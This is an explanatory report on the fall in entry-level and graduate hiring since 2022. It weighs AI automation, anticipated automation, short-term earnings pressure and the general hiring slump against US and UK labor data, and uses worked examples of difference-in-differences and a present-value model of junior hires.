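# Why Firms Cut Entry-Level Hiring: AI, Short-Term Shareholder Pressure, and What the Junior Hiring Data Show

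## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

An entry-level job, or junior job, is one open to people with little or no experience, such as a graduate's first job on a software team. Since 2022 many firms, especially in technology, have hired fewer people into such jobs. One explanation is that artificial intelligence (AI) now does the work juniors used to do, or that managers expect it soon will. Another is short-termism, which means giving up investments that would pay off later in order to raise earnings or the share price now. Hiring a junior is such an investment, because the firm pays for training first and gets its return later. A manager under pressure to raise this year's profit therefore has a reason to skip a year's junior hiring, whether or not AI could replace the recruits.

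A hypothetical software firm hired 100 graduates in 2021 and hires 40 now. Its payroll would look the same whatever caused the drop.

### Four claims that people often run together

Suppose AI tools now write the routine code and tests that the firm's graduates used to write. This claim is about what the firm does now, so an outsider could check it by finding out whether the firm uses AI and for which tasks. But using AI for a junior's tasks does not always eliminate the junior's job. Economists distinguish automation use, in which AI does a task in a worker's place, from complementary use, in which AI helps a worker do it. *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), describes a call center where an AI assistant raised output by 15% overall and by 30% among novices. An employer could take that result as a reason to hire more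 novices or fewer.

The managers may instead believe that AI will do the work in two years. They stop recruiting now because graduates who start today would finish learning the job just as it disappeared, while the remaining staff carry on much as before. This is an anticipatory cut. Emily Rose McRae, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told the trade publication HR Dive that employers are still speculating about what AI will bring them. According to McRae, some cut first and hope that later gains from AI will justify the cuts.

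Even without AI, a firm may cancel its graduate intake because it is about to miss its earnings target, the profit per share that analysts forecast or management has promised for the quarter or year. Canceling the intake saves salaries and supervisors' time immediately, while the resulting shortage of experienced staff appears years later, perhaps under a different chief executive.

Finally, sales may be weak or credit expensive, or the firm may have hired too many people in 2021. Managers who cut for these reasons sometimes blame AI anyway, because it makes a better story than a hiring mistake. This is called AI washing. SIEPR attributes some of the layoffs that companies blame on AI to earlier overhiring, and others to firms wanting to free up cash for AI investment. Layoffs made to free up cash don't fit neatly into any of the four claims, because AI spending causes them but AI hasn't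 taken over anyone's tasks.

More than one claim can be true of the same firm. The anticipatory cut and the cut for near-term earnings are the hardest to distinguish. A manager who cancels an intake expecting the jobs to vanish soon may be right, in which case the firm loses nothing by skipping the training, whereas a short-termist manager cancels training that would have been profitable. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the manager believed and whether the belief was reasonable, and hiring figures include neither. The four claims do, however, imply different patterns in where and when junior hiring should fall.

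| Claim | Age | Occupation | Type of firm | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the junior's work | Juniors lose; experienced staff hold steady or gain | Jobs whose tasks AI can already do | Firms that use AI, more than similar firms that do not | After the firm starts using capable tools |
| Managers expect that AI soon will | Juniors lose, mainly through canceled hiring | Jobs that managers think AI will take, even where it does little today | Firms with AI plans, whether or not they use AI yet | Before AI does the work; follows news about AI |
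| Managers protect near-term earnings | Juniors lose, because their return comes late | Any job with costly training | Firms with traded shares, above all those close to missing a target | Around earnings pressure, in any year, including years before 2022 |
| Ordinary causes, sometimes with AI as the stated reason | Most ages, with newcomers hit first | Jobs in weak, indebted or overstaffed lines of business | Firms with falling sales, dear credit or a hiring boom behind them | With the business cycle; from 2022 if interest rates are the cause |

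All four claims predict that juniors fare worse than their seniors, so the age column does the least to separate them, and a finding that young workers suffered most doesn't by itself favor any of them. Timing is more useful. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, when, as SIEPR points out, AI models could still do very little. AI is therefore very unlikely to have caused a drop in junior hiring that began in mid-2022.

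### What the measures count

In news reports, "hiring" can mean any of several measures, which do not always move together. A job posting is an advertisement. The official counterpart is the job opening, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts in its monthly survey of employers, the *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*. A position is open only if work is available, the job could start within 30 days and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The 30-day rule can leave out jobs for graduates. A bank that interviews students in October for jobs starting in July has no openings to report for them that autumn, and by July it has already filled the places, so they may never be counted.

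A hire is an addition to the payroll, and the hiring rate is the number of hires over a period as a share of employment. Hires include a graduate starting a first job, a 45-year-old moving from a competitor, and a worker called back after a layoff of more than a week. Openings can rise without an increase in hires. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the openings rate reached 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance had 162,000 more openings than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more. Both fields look vulnerable to AI. Yet the hiring rate stayed at 3.4%. Openings alone would suggest a recovery in white-collar work, but that recovery had not yet put more people into jobs.

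The separation rate is the corresponding share for departures of any kind, including quits, layoffs and retirements. The change in employment equals hires minus separations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026) reported 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October.

This arithmetic means employment can fall without any layoffs. If the software firm has 300 juniors and a third of them quit or are promoted each year, hiring 100 recruits a year keeps the number at 300. With 40 recruits a year, it falls to 240 after one year and 200 after two, and eventually settles at 120. Something similar seems to have happened nationally. The economist Tyler Atkinson, whose work the Dallas Fed (a regional branch of the central bank) has published, attributes the fall in employment among workers under 25 to new entrants failing to find jobs, not to layoffs.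 Studies that define juniors by age, often as 22 to 25, also have to account for workers who leave the group when they turn 26 but keep their jobs.

The unemployment rate comes from a separate survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work. A graduate searching for a first job counts as unemployed, but one who gives up and enrolls in a master's program does not, and one who waits tables while applying to law firms counts as employed. The rate can therefore fall without more people finding work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), it fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, though about 120,000 fewer people had jobs. It fell because the labor force,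 meaning everyone who works or is looking for work, had shrunk by about a million. For young people, the share of the whole age group in work is often a more reliable measure.

### AI exposure and difference-in-differences

Most studies lack data from inside firms, so they start with occupations. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do, or how much of it people already use AI for. It does not measure whether an employer uses AI. One common index, by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. Researchers rank occupations by exposure and divide them into five equal groups called exposure quintiles. Software developers and customer service representatives rank high, while roofers rank low.

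SIEPR found that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This is good evidence against large AI job losses across the whole workforce, but much weaker evidence about entry-level jobs. The household survey records the occupation of an unemployed person's last job, so graduates who have never worked can't be assigned to any fifth.

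SIEPR compared one group's change over time with another's, which is the core of a method called difference-in-differences. An invented example using the number of employed people aged 22 to 25 shows the steps.

| Young workers in | 2022 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Least exposed occupations | 1,000 | 1,080 | +8% |

The exposed occupations alone show a 10% loss, but young workers elsewhere gained 8% over the same years, so the gap between the groups is 18 percentage points. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would number 1,080, and it is 180 people, or 17%, short of that. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports its main result as this kind of percentage shortfall. Using US payroll records through June 2026, it finds that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations is 19% below where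 it would be had it matched that of less-exposed young workers. It finds no comparable gap among experienced workers.

The method assumes that, without AI, employment in the two groups would have changed at the same rate. If higher interest rates hurt software firms but not roofing firms, part of the 18-point gap would be due to interest rates. A triple difference partly corrects for this by also comparing older workers in the same two groups of occupations. If older workers' employment grew 3% in the exposed occupations and 5% in the others, subtracting that 2-point gap leaves 16 points specific to young workers. The subtraction removes only shocks that affect young and old workers equally, and a firm short of credit may well cut its graduates first. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, applied a triple difference to early-career hiring and found some evidence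 that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT.

Exposure also cannot distinguish a fall in hiring because AI does the work from a fall because managers expect it to, since both would lower hiring in the same occupations. To tell them apart, researchers need to identify AI adopters, which are firms that a study classes as using AI by a stated test, such as the wording of their job advertisements or a survey answer.

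### The low-hire, low-fire labor market

Junior hiring fell while overall hiring was also falling. In September 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, described a "low-firing, low-hiring environment." The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) reports that the monthly hiring rate fell from 4.1% in early 2023 to 3.3% in December 2025, half a point above the record low of June 2009, while layoffs were only 1.1% a month. By October 2026 the hiring rate was still only 3.4%. With nearly 160 million jobs in the economy, the drop since early 2023 means about 1.1 million fewer hires a month.

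"Low-fire" is a slightly misleading label. In the Cleveland Fed's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026), Bruce Fallick explains that some people use it to mean few layoffs, while others mean few separations of any kind, most of which are usually quits. Hires and quits normally fall together in recessions, when layoffs rise, but this time they fell while layoffs were low. Fallick thinks this mostly continues a decline in job turnover that other researchers date to the early 1980s or before. An older and better-educated workforce accounts for perhaps half of that decline, and economists do not understand the rest well.

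Such a market can add jobs and still be hard to enter. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) calculated that in April 2026 employers hired at a rate of 3.2% and lost workers at a rate of 3.1%, so employment grew even though employers hired few people. People who already have jobs can stay in them, but newcomers need a vacancy, and the figures for young people reflect that. In the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), William Rodgers and Alice Kassens found that the share of 18-to-24-year-olds in work had fallen substantially since April 2023, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 had hardly changed. Among college graduates new to the labor market, that share fell by 3.2 percentage points.

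Fewer quits also hurt newcomers indirectly. When a senior employee leaves, a colleague moves up, someone else takes the colleague's place, and the chain of vacancies ends, in principle, with an entry-level opening. Cheremukhin and Rincker, in *Climbing the employment ladder tough when bottom rung is broken* (2026), tested whether job-switching by employed workers still lowers unemployment a few months later, as it did in the 2010s. The link now looks weak, slow or broken, even though switching picked up again in 2025. They offer three possible reasons: new vacancies may require AI-related skills that the unemployed lack, firms that overhired in 2022 may be shrinking by not replacing leavers, and nervous employers may prefer to pay extra for proven workers. They also dispute the "low-fire" half of the phrase, arguing that firing is high relative to its long downward trend and explains roughly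 half of the rise in unemployment between late 2023 and late 2025.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) identifies the general slump in hiring, rather than AI, as the main reason graduates are struggling. Hiring fell across industries, but it fell less in those where young graduates tend to work. The information sector, which commentators watch most closely for signs of AI's effects, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. These findings are a good reason not to attribute every weak jobs figure to AI. But the hiring survey doesn't record workers' age or occupation, so it would show no change if a bank replaced its graduate intake with the same number of experienced recruits.

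The institute's series allows a rough estimate of how much of the drop in graduate hiring at the invented software firm a general slump could explain. The national hiring rate averaged 4.3% in 2021, and October 2026's 3.4% is about a fifth lower. If the firm had kept the same number of staff and followed the national rate, it would now hire about 78 graduates instead of 40. The base year matters because 2021 was a boom; from the 2019 average of 3.9%, the fall is only about an eighth. A slump that hit newcomers hardest would also cut graduate hiring by more than the average, so 78 is probably too high. That leaves up to 38 of the 60 missing hires to be explained by something specific to juniors or to firms like this one.

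## How far junior and intern hiring has fallen

The invented firm's cut from 100 graduates to 40 is close to what the largest technology companies have done. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm, estimates that 12 of them, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, hire about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019, and that early-stage startups hire about 76% fewer. Outside technology most of the changes are smaller, and some employer surveys report increases. Much of the disagreement arises because the series start in different years and count different things.

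### Technology

SignalFire uses online profiles rather than payrolls. Its database covers more than 650 million people, whose job changes it tracks on LinkedIn, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Low Hire, Low Fire’*. If someone starts a job in May but doesn't update their profile until September, the hire is missing until then, so hiring in the latest months may look weaker than it was. SignalFire lists the 12 companies in its methodology note but doesn't define an entry-level hire. Fortune (2025) gives the typical definition as a job that requires no more than a year of full-time experience and includes on-the-job training. SignalFire also invests in startups and uses the database to help them recruit, so it is not a disinterested source. Still, late profile updates or a loose definition seem unlikely to explain a 65% fall by themselves.

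Part of that fall comes from a drop in total hiring, which is 25% below 2019 at the 12 companies. Fortune reported, from SignalFire's 2025 edition, that graduates made up 15% of big-tech hires before the pandemic. If a company that hired 1,000 people in 2019, 150 of them graduates, followed SignalFire's averages, it would now hire 750 people, about 52 of them graduates. Had graduates kept their 15% share, it would hire about 112 of them. So the company would hire 98 fewer graduates than in 2019, 38 because it hires fewer people overall and 60 because it prefers experienced people.

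Graduates' share of hires in this example ends up at 7%. Dataconomy reported the same figure from SignalFire's 2025 edition, which covered hiring in 2024. The two editions cover slightly different groups of companies, 15 in one and 12 in the other, but the matching figures suggest that most of the shift toward experienced people had happened by 2024. Big tech companies hired 25% fewer graduates in 2024 than in 2023 and 27% more people with two to five years of experience, according to the technology site Tech.co.

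The startup figure is harder to believe. Dataconomy, citing the 2025 edition, reported that graduate hiring at startups was a little over 30% below its pre-pandemic level. For the drop to reach 76% a year later, startups would have had to cut their remaining graduate hiring by about two-thirds while their total hiring stayed near its 2019 level. It seems likelier that SignalFire changed which startups or recruits it counts.

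The base year matters even more than these details. Tech hiring boomed in 2021 and 2022, so the fall is much larger when measured from 2022 than from 2019. The first two columns below are SignalFire's figures for hires at all levels, and the last is calculated from them.

| Employers | 2022 peak against 2019 | Now against 2019 | Now against the 2022 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 large technology companies | +63% | −25% | −54% |
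| Early-stage startups | +71% | −4% | −44% |

Startup hiring is almost back to its 2019 level but is still nearly half below its 2022 level. If graduates made up the same share of hires at the 2022 peak as in 2019, which is only a guess, junior hiring at the large companies has fallen by nearly 80% since 2022. The year 2019 is the better baseline for judging whether hiring is unusually low, because 2022 was the top of a boom. SignalFire uses both baselines. It found that 2025 graduates of the top 20 US computer science programs were 45% less likely to get a job at one of the 12 companies than the class of 2022, which graduated at the peak.

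Engineering hiring has fallen less than junior hiring. At the 12 companies, it is only 11% below 2019, while hiring is down 36% in marketing, 39% in product management and 48% in design. Engineers' share of all hires rose from 46% to 55%, which implies that hiring for all other roles fell by almost two-fifths. These figures cover all levels of experience, so the 36% drop in marketing does not measure the change in junior marketing jobs.

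### Accounting, banking and other fields

The largest published fall in accounting comes from Britain. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) cites falls of 44% in graduate and entry-level accounting jobs and 62% in human resources. Both figures come from a June 2025 Telegraph article, and Brooks doesn't give their starting date. They are better evidence that openings had fallen sharply by mid-2025 than of how much accounting firms are recruiting now.

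For large professional services firms, including the Big Four accounting firms, the evidence is mostly testimony. Imperial College London's *The graduate labour market in Spring 2026* (2026) summarizes a March 2026 Bank of England report in which some large firms described lower demand for graduates, citing cost pressures and a drop in routine entry-level work. *More Degrees, Tougher Odds* (2026), by the market research company IBISWorld, describes commercial banks and consultancies trimming their graduate classes and postponing start dates since the post-pandemic boom cooled. Postponing start dates moves hires from one year to the next, so some of the fall at these firms may be a delay.

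The industries cutting graduate hiring are a mix of office-based and other work, as are those expanding it. The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a US body for campus recruiters, surveys employers about their hiring plans for each graduating class. Its *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) lists the information industry first among those planning more graduate hires, followed by engineering services, wholesale trade and construction. The industries planning cuts are utilities and several kinds of manufacturing, including electronics and pharmaceuticals. In Britain, Powell's *UK graduate hiring falls* (2025) reported the steepest graduate cuts in pharmaceuticals and information technology. Among postings for US students, government employers made the sharpest cuts in 2025, because of hiring freezes, according to Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about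 the labor market* (2026). Postings by tech companies fell 9% that year.

### Britain's two answers, 45% and 8%

Adzuna, a job search site, counted 8,383 advertised graduate jobs in Britain in July 2026, according to HR Brew's *Job openings for recent graduates in the UK are down 45%* (2026). That was 45% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest number since the site began counting in 2016. Advertised entry-level jobs, a broader category, fell by only 8.1%, with the largest declines in healthcare, hospitality and logistics. If an employer retitles its "graduate analyst" job "junior analyst", the advert may move from the first count to the second even though the job is the same.

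The 45% fall in the year to July 2026 overlaps with a fall of nearly 45% that Eastern Eye (2025) reported for the year to November 2025. Working back from the July 2026 figure gives about 15,200 graduate adverts in July 2025. In January 2026 the number fell below 10,000 for the first time, according to City AM's *Job vacancies at lowest level since 2021 as London worst affected* (2026). That is a drop of more than a third in six months, though the season may explain some of it. Both annual figures include at least part of this drop, so treating them as successive falls would give a total of 70% and count some of the decline twice.

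The Institute of Student Employers (ISE), whose members are mainly large firms with formal graduate programs, asks employers how many people they hired. Its head of insights, Tyler (2025), reported that 155 members hired 8% fewer graduates in the 2024–25 recruiting year, the largest drop since a 12% fall in 2020. Tyler's *Three key trends in graduate recruitment this year* (2025) reports that 42% of employers had cut graduate hiring and 25% had kept it level. Members had expected student vacancies to fall by another 7% in 2026, but in October ISE (2026) reported that graduate jobs had stabilized.

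Stephen Isherwood, ISE's joint chief executive, responded to the 45% figure in a statement by ISE (2026). He pointed out that graduates compete for many jobs not labelled "graduate," and that employers swamped with applicants may advertise less or find recruits through LinkedIn. Adverts can also fall faster than hiring because one advert can cover many places. Suppose a bank advertises 200 graduate places in one advert, and ten small firms advertise one place each. If the small firms stop hiring, adverts fall from 11 to 1, or 91%, while places fall from 210 to 200, or about 5%.

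Prospects Luminate, a British site on graduate careers, noted unusually strong pushback from recruiters against Adzuna's data but warned against dismissing it. That seems right, because a rival job site also found that graduate postings in the first half of 2026 were at their lowest since 2020, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[UK] Graduate job postings lowest since pandemic while AI skills demand climbs* (2026). Adverts have clearly fallen a long way. For large employers, ISE's smaller figure is better evidence of hiring because it counts people rather than adverts, but it can't rule out much deeper cuts at the small firms outside ISE's membership.

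Graduate hiring looks steadier in Ireland, where Trinity College Dublin (2026) found that 66% of 269 employers surveyed intended to hire graduates as planned and 24% intended to hire more cautiously. However, the survey included only employers that had hired graduates or interns in 2025–26, so it excluded companies that had already stopped hiring them.

### American hiring plans and internships

Gray (2026), in *Employers Expect to Hire 5.6% More New College Graduates This Year*, reports NACE's latest forecast for the class of 2026. Employers with more than 5,000 staff planned to hire 8.7% more graduates. Both this increase and the 65% fall SignalFire reports can be true, because NACE compares each class with the one before. A company that hired 35 graduates for every 100 it hired in 2019 would hire about 38 after an 8.7% increase.

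The forecast is also less reliable than it looks. In autumn 2025, NACE's *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026* (2025) reported that employers expected to hire 1.6% more graduates from the same class, based on the mean of their answers. The median, which a few very large increases can't distort, was −2.4%. NACE switched to the median in spring, so the fair comparison is between −2.4% and +5.6%, a larger improvement than the headlines suggest.

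Yet the 5.6% is hard to reconcile with NACE's other spring figures. Of 166 employers, 34% planned to hire more graduates, 55% to hire the same number and 11% to hire fewer. If most planned no change, the median change should be about zero. NACE may have calculated the 5.6% from the median number of hires in each year, or employers may have counted small increases as no change. Either way, the share of employers planning to hire more is easier to interpret than the 5.6%.

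The employers who answer NACE's survey are a small and probably favorable sample. In spring 2026, 185 responded, including only a fifth of eligible NACE members, and firms that belong to a campus recruiting association are more likely than others to be recruiting. Employers' plans also change. NACE's *Job Outlook 2023 Spring Update* (2023) shows that in autumn 2022 employers planned to hire nearly 15% more graduates from the class of 2023 than from the previous class, but by spring they planned only 3.9% more. NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024) reported a planned increase of 7.3% for the class of 2025, but employers described a tight market by the end of that recruiting year. The improvement in 2026 is therefore good evidence that employers became more optimistic between September and March, but weaker evidence that they hired more people.

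Intern hiring is similarly divided. NACE found that US employers expected to hire nearly 4% more interns for the summer of 2026. In Britain, employers cut internships and placements while applications for university-level internships rose 27%, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). Fortune reported that companies were converting fewer internships into permanent jobs, a decline that intern numbers don't reflect.

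### Applications per job

Students usually experience the decline as more competition for each job. Central Washington University reports that US students in the class of 2026 had submitted 23 applications per full-time job, compared with 11 for the class of 2023. Its figures appear to come from Handshake, a job platform for students. Brooks gives a British average of 141 applications per graduate job in 2026, up from 86 in 2023. ISE (2025) put the number at 38 in 2002–03.

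These ratios rise when jobs disappear and also when each student applies for more jobs. The British numbers allow a rough check. ISE's members cut graduate hiring by 8% in 2024–25, the first cut since 2020, and reported stable numbers the next year. If applications had stayed the same, an 8% cut would have raised the ratio by about 9%. It rose by 64%, so most of the increase must come from more applications. ISE attributes the soaring number of applications to automated tools. The ratios are therefore a poor guide to how many jobs have gone, although they do show how hard it is to get one.

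Some of the extra competition is real, since Britain's statistics office counted 2.6 unemployed people per vacancy at the end of 2025, up from 1.9 a year earlier (ONS, 2026). Brooks also reports a 62% increase in graduates applying for jobs meant for 16-to-18-year-olds, so a fall in graduate recruitment may push school leavers out of work too.

### Graduate unemployment

Unemployment among young US graduates has risen since 2022, but not dramatically, even though there are far fewer junior jobs. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found that the rate among bachelor's degree holders aged 22 to 25 who were not studying further was 6.3% in summer 2022, 7.8% in summer 2024 and 7.3% in summer 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made little difference. Young graduates also did not fare significantly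 worse than people of the same age without degrees, or than graduates aged 30 to 49.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figures sound worse. According to Dataconomy's account of SignalFire's 2025 edition, the unemployment rate of new graduates had risen 30% since September 2022, against 18% for all workers. These are relative increases, so a rise from 4.0% to 5.2% would count as 30%. Measured the same way, Fairlie and Wu's rate rose 24% by 2024 and 16% by 2026. The two sources therefore differ less than "30%" and "1 percentage point" suggest, and the later date accounts for some of the remaining difference.

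Fairlie and Wu's result is consistent with the shortfall of young workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, because graduates who take other work count as employed. British data give some support to the idea that graduates are settling for different jobs. The London Mathematical Society (2026) reports that 71.9% of employed graduates were in professional-level work, down from 75.1% a year earlier. That fall of 3.2 percentage points in one year is larger than the rise in US graduate unemployment over four years.

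### When the declines began

In Britain, permanent hiring of workers of all ages stopped falling in July 2026 after a 45-month decline (Ingham, 2026, *Permanent hiring stops falling for first time in nearly four years*). The decline therefore began in October 2022, several months after the Bank of England and the Fed began raising interest rates and a month before ChatGPT's release. In other data series, the decline begins at quite different times.

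| Source | What it counts | When the change began |
|---|---|---|
| SignalFire | All hires at 12 large US technology companies | After the 2022 peak; crash in early 2023 |
| NACE | US employers' plans for graduate hires | Plans weakened between autumn 2022 and spring 2023 |
| TechSpot | US unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 | Higher in 2024 than in 2022, then slightly lower |
| Tyler | Graduates hired by large British employers | 2024–25 recruiting year |
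| Brooks | British graduate job listings | By mid-2025 at the latest |

SignalFire's 2025 edition helps show when graduates' share of big tech hires fell. If the share was 15% in 2019 and 7% in 2024, and the 2024 figure was 25% below the 2023 figure, the share in 2023 was a little over 9%. That means about 70% of the fall from 2019 to 2024 had happened by the end of 2023. Tech.co describes the 25% as a fall in the number of graduates hired rather than in their share, but that reading gives almost the same answer. Figures for these three years don't show how much of the earlier fall came during the pandemic, how much in the boom, and how much in 2023.

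Because banks and consultancies recruit far ahead, their decisions also appear late in the data. Someone who joined a bank in July 2023 may have accepted the job in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release and six months into the Fed's rate rises. If a bank decided in spring 2023 to shrink its intake, the full effect would have appeared only in 2024. For these employers, a fall in graduate starts during 2023 mostly reflects decisions made in 2022. The first fall that ISE recorded, in 2024–25, reflects decisions made well after the rate rises and ChatGPT's release.

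## What a junior hire costs and what it returns

In the first year, a graduate usually costs an employer more than he or she produces. Pay is only part of the cost, because senior colleagues have to explain the work, check it and sometimes redo it. The firm earns its money back in later years, if the graduate stays. It can value this investment as it would value a new machine, by adding up each year's gain or loss and giving less weight to years that are further off or less certain:

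V = Σ S_t (y_t − c) / (1 + r)^t

Σ means adding up over the years t. The first year is year 0, so the formula does not discount it. S_t is the chance that the junior is still at the firm, y_t is the value of what the junior produces that year, and c is the yearly cost, including seniors' time. The discount rate r measures how much less the firm values money that arrives later. At 10%, a profit of 110 next year is worth 100 today. Hiring is profitable if V is positive.

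A hypothetical junior costs $100,000 a year and produces work worth $60,000 in the first year, then $100,000, $130,000, $150,000 and $150,000 in the next four. A fifth of such juniors leave each year, and r is 10%.

| Year | Chance of still being there | Output minus cost | Discount factor | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.000 | −40 | 1.000 | −40.0 |
| Two | 0.800 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.0 |
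| Three | 0.640 | +30 | 0.826 | +15.9 |
| Four | 0.512 | +50 | 0.751 | +19.2 |
| Five | 0.410 | +50 | 0.683 | +14.0 |
| Total | | | | +9.1 |

Hiring this junior produces a small net gain over five years. The firm is still $24,000 behind after three years, and an extra cost of a little over $3,000 a year would wipe out the gain. That is about half an hour a week from a senior colleague who costs $120 an hour. A sixth year like the fifth would add another $10,000, so a manager who looks only five years ahead undervalues the junior even with a modest discount rate.

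### Different causes of the same refusal

Because V starts close to zero, a moderate change in any one of the inputs can reverse the decision.

| What changes | V |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +9.1 |
| The firm discounts at 25% instead of 10% | −6.2 |
| AI takes over 15 of the junior's first-year output | −5.9 |
| Managers expect AI to take over 15 of output in each of years three to five | −8.8 |
| Weak demand lowers the value of everything the junior produces by 5% | −6.0 |
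| The junior learns faster and produces 80, 120, 140, 150 and 150 | +48.9 |

The four negative rows correspond to short-termism, AI doing junior work now, an anticipatory cut and an ordinary slump. In each case, a manager who calculates correctly leaves the job unfilled, so the cause can't be identified from total junior hiring. A fall to 40 hires rather than none isn't evidence of a milder cause either. V varies between hires because some teams train better and some recruits learn faster, so a change that lowers V for every hire can still leave it above zero for the best few.

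The discount rate, r, can rise because managers become more impatient or because borrowing becomes more expensive. In this example, more expensive borrowing alone would not bring V down to zero. The Federal Reserve's increases of 2022 and 2023 added about five percentage points to interest rates, but V is still +3.1 at an r of 15% and reaches zero only at about 18%. An outsider could check whether a firm is also cutting research and other spending that pays off slowly. A firm that discounts at 25% should be making those cuts too, whereas a firm that is reacting to AI has reason to cut only the jobs AI affects.

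The row on expected automation assumes the managers' forecast is certain, which it rarely is. Suppose they see an even chance that AI will make juniors worth 30 a year more from year three, because juniors will use it well, and an even chance that AI will make them worth 60 a year less. The average is a loss of 15, the same as in the table, so a firm that had to keep its juniors would again get −8.8. But a firm that could dismiss them for free at the end of year two would avoid the bad outcome and keep the good one, and V would rise to +2.4. Uncertainty about AI is therefore a weaker reason to stop hiring juniors than confidence that AI will replace them. Willison (2026) quotes findings from a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks that describe juniors as a call option on future productivity. A call option is the right to buy something later at a price agreed now, and it is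 worth more when the future is less certain. The retreat's findings are practitioners' opinions, but the arithmetic behind this one is sound.

V measures the value of hiring a junior against hiring nobody, but many firms could hire an experienced developer instead. One who costs 150 and produces 170 from the first day, with the same chance of leaving as the junior, has a V of +58. A firm that can find such people will prefer them to the junior, which may be why big technology companies have shifted their hiring toward people with a few years of experience. This works only while enough other firms train juniors. If they all look for experienced staff, pay rises, and once the developer costs 167, the junior is the better investment. Refactoring, a newsletter for engineering managers, also argues for hiring juniors, on the practical grounds that senior engineers are slow and expensive to recruit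 and leave when they stop learning, and that juniors who have grown up inside the firm can replace them.

### Whether AI shortens the ramp

The largest change in the table is the favorable one, and Kent Beck, a veteran programmer, argues in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better* that AI can bring it about. Beck calls the ramp the "valley of regret," the period when a junior costs more than he or she produces. In any month before it ends, the junior might quit or the firm might run out of money. At 20% yearly attrition, about 36% of juniors leave during a 24-month ramp (1 − 0.8²), but only about 15% leave if AI cuts the ramp to nine months. The gain comes from using AI to learn. Instead of spending three hours working out which piece of ready-made code to use, a junior spends twenty minutes judging the options AI has found and uses the time saved to understand the result.

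The percentages follow correctly from the ramp lengths, but Beck assumed those lengths rather than measuring them. A company that sells AI code-review software sponsored the post. The calculation also stops when a junior's output first covers his or her cost, before the firm has recovered its earlier losses. In the worked example, the junior starts making money for the firm after two years, as in Beck's slow case, but does not pay back the first year's loss until year four, by which time 49% of recruits have left. With the faster ramp in the table, payback comes early in year three, when 36% have left. AI would still improve the bet, but by less than Beck's comparison of 36% with 15% suggests.

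DX, which sells tools for measuring software teams, has measured ramp time to a much earlier milestone. It counts the days until a new engineer's tenth pull request, a proposed change to the code, is accepted. DX's *AI cuts onboarding time in half for new hires in the enterprise* found that in six multinational companies, engineers who used AI daily took 49 days, weekly users 73.5, monthly users 84 and non-users 91. DX's *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI* (2026) put the average for daily users in a sample of 400 companies at 33 days, down from 39 in late 2025.

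The figures cover new hires of all levels, including experienced engineers who had only to learn a new codebase. The engineers were not assigned to use AI, and those who used it daily may have been quicker anyway, or in jobs with more code to write. The steady order from daily to monthly users could reflect these differences or an effect of AI. The saving of 42 days is also much smaller than the 15 months in Beck's argument. DX cautions that the measure does not capture the quality of the changes, the rework they cause or how well new hires understand the system. It quotes a Microsoft researcher, Brian Houck, who says that a developer's first ten pull requests give him a better than even chance of predicting that person's output pattern two years later. That link is based on developers in general, and it may weaken when AI writes much of the code in those first ten.

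### Whether juniors learn more or less with AI

Beck's case depends on juniors becoming skilled sooner, which is different from finishing tasks sooner. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured both by having 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that lets a program do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on reading code, finding errors and explaining the concepts. The AI group scored 17% lower, about two grade points, and was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

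Quiz scores seem to have depended a good deal on how people used the assistant. Those who gave it the whole task averaged 39%, those who kept asking it to fix errors averaged 24%, and those who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, since the 26 AI users were divided into six patterns of use, and people who ask for explanations may be better learners to begin with. The trial is also limited evidence about graduates, because more than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience and only four had three years or fewer. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the session lasted about an hour, while a junior hire's ramp-up takes a year or two.

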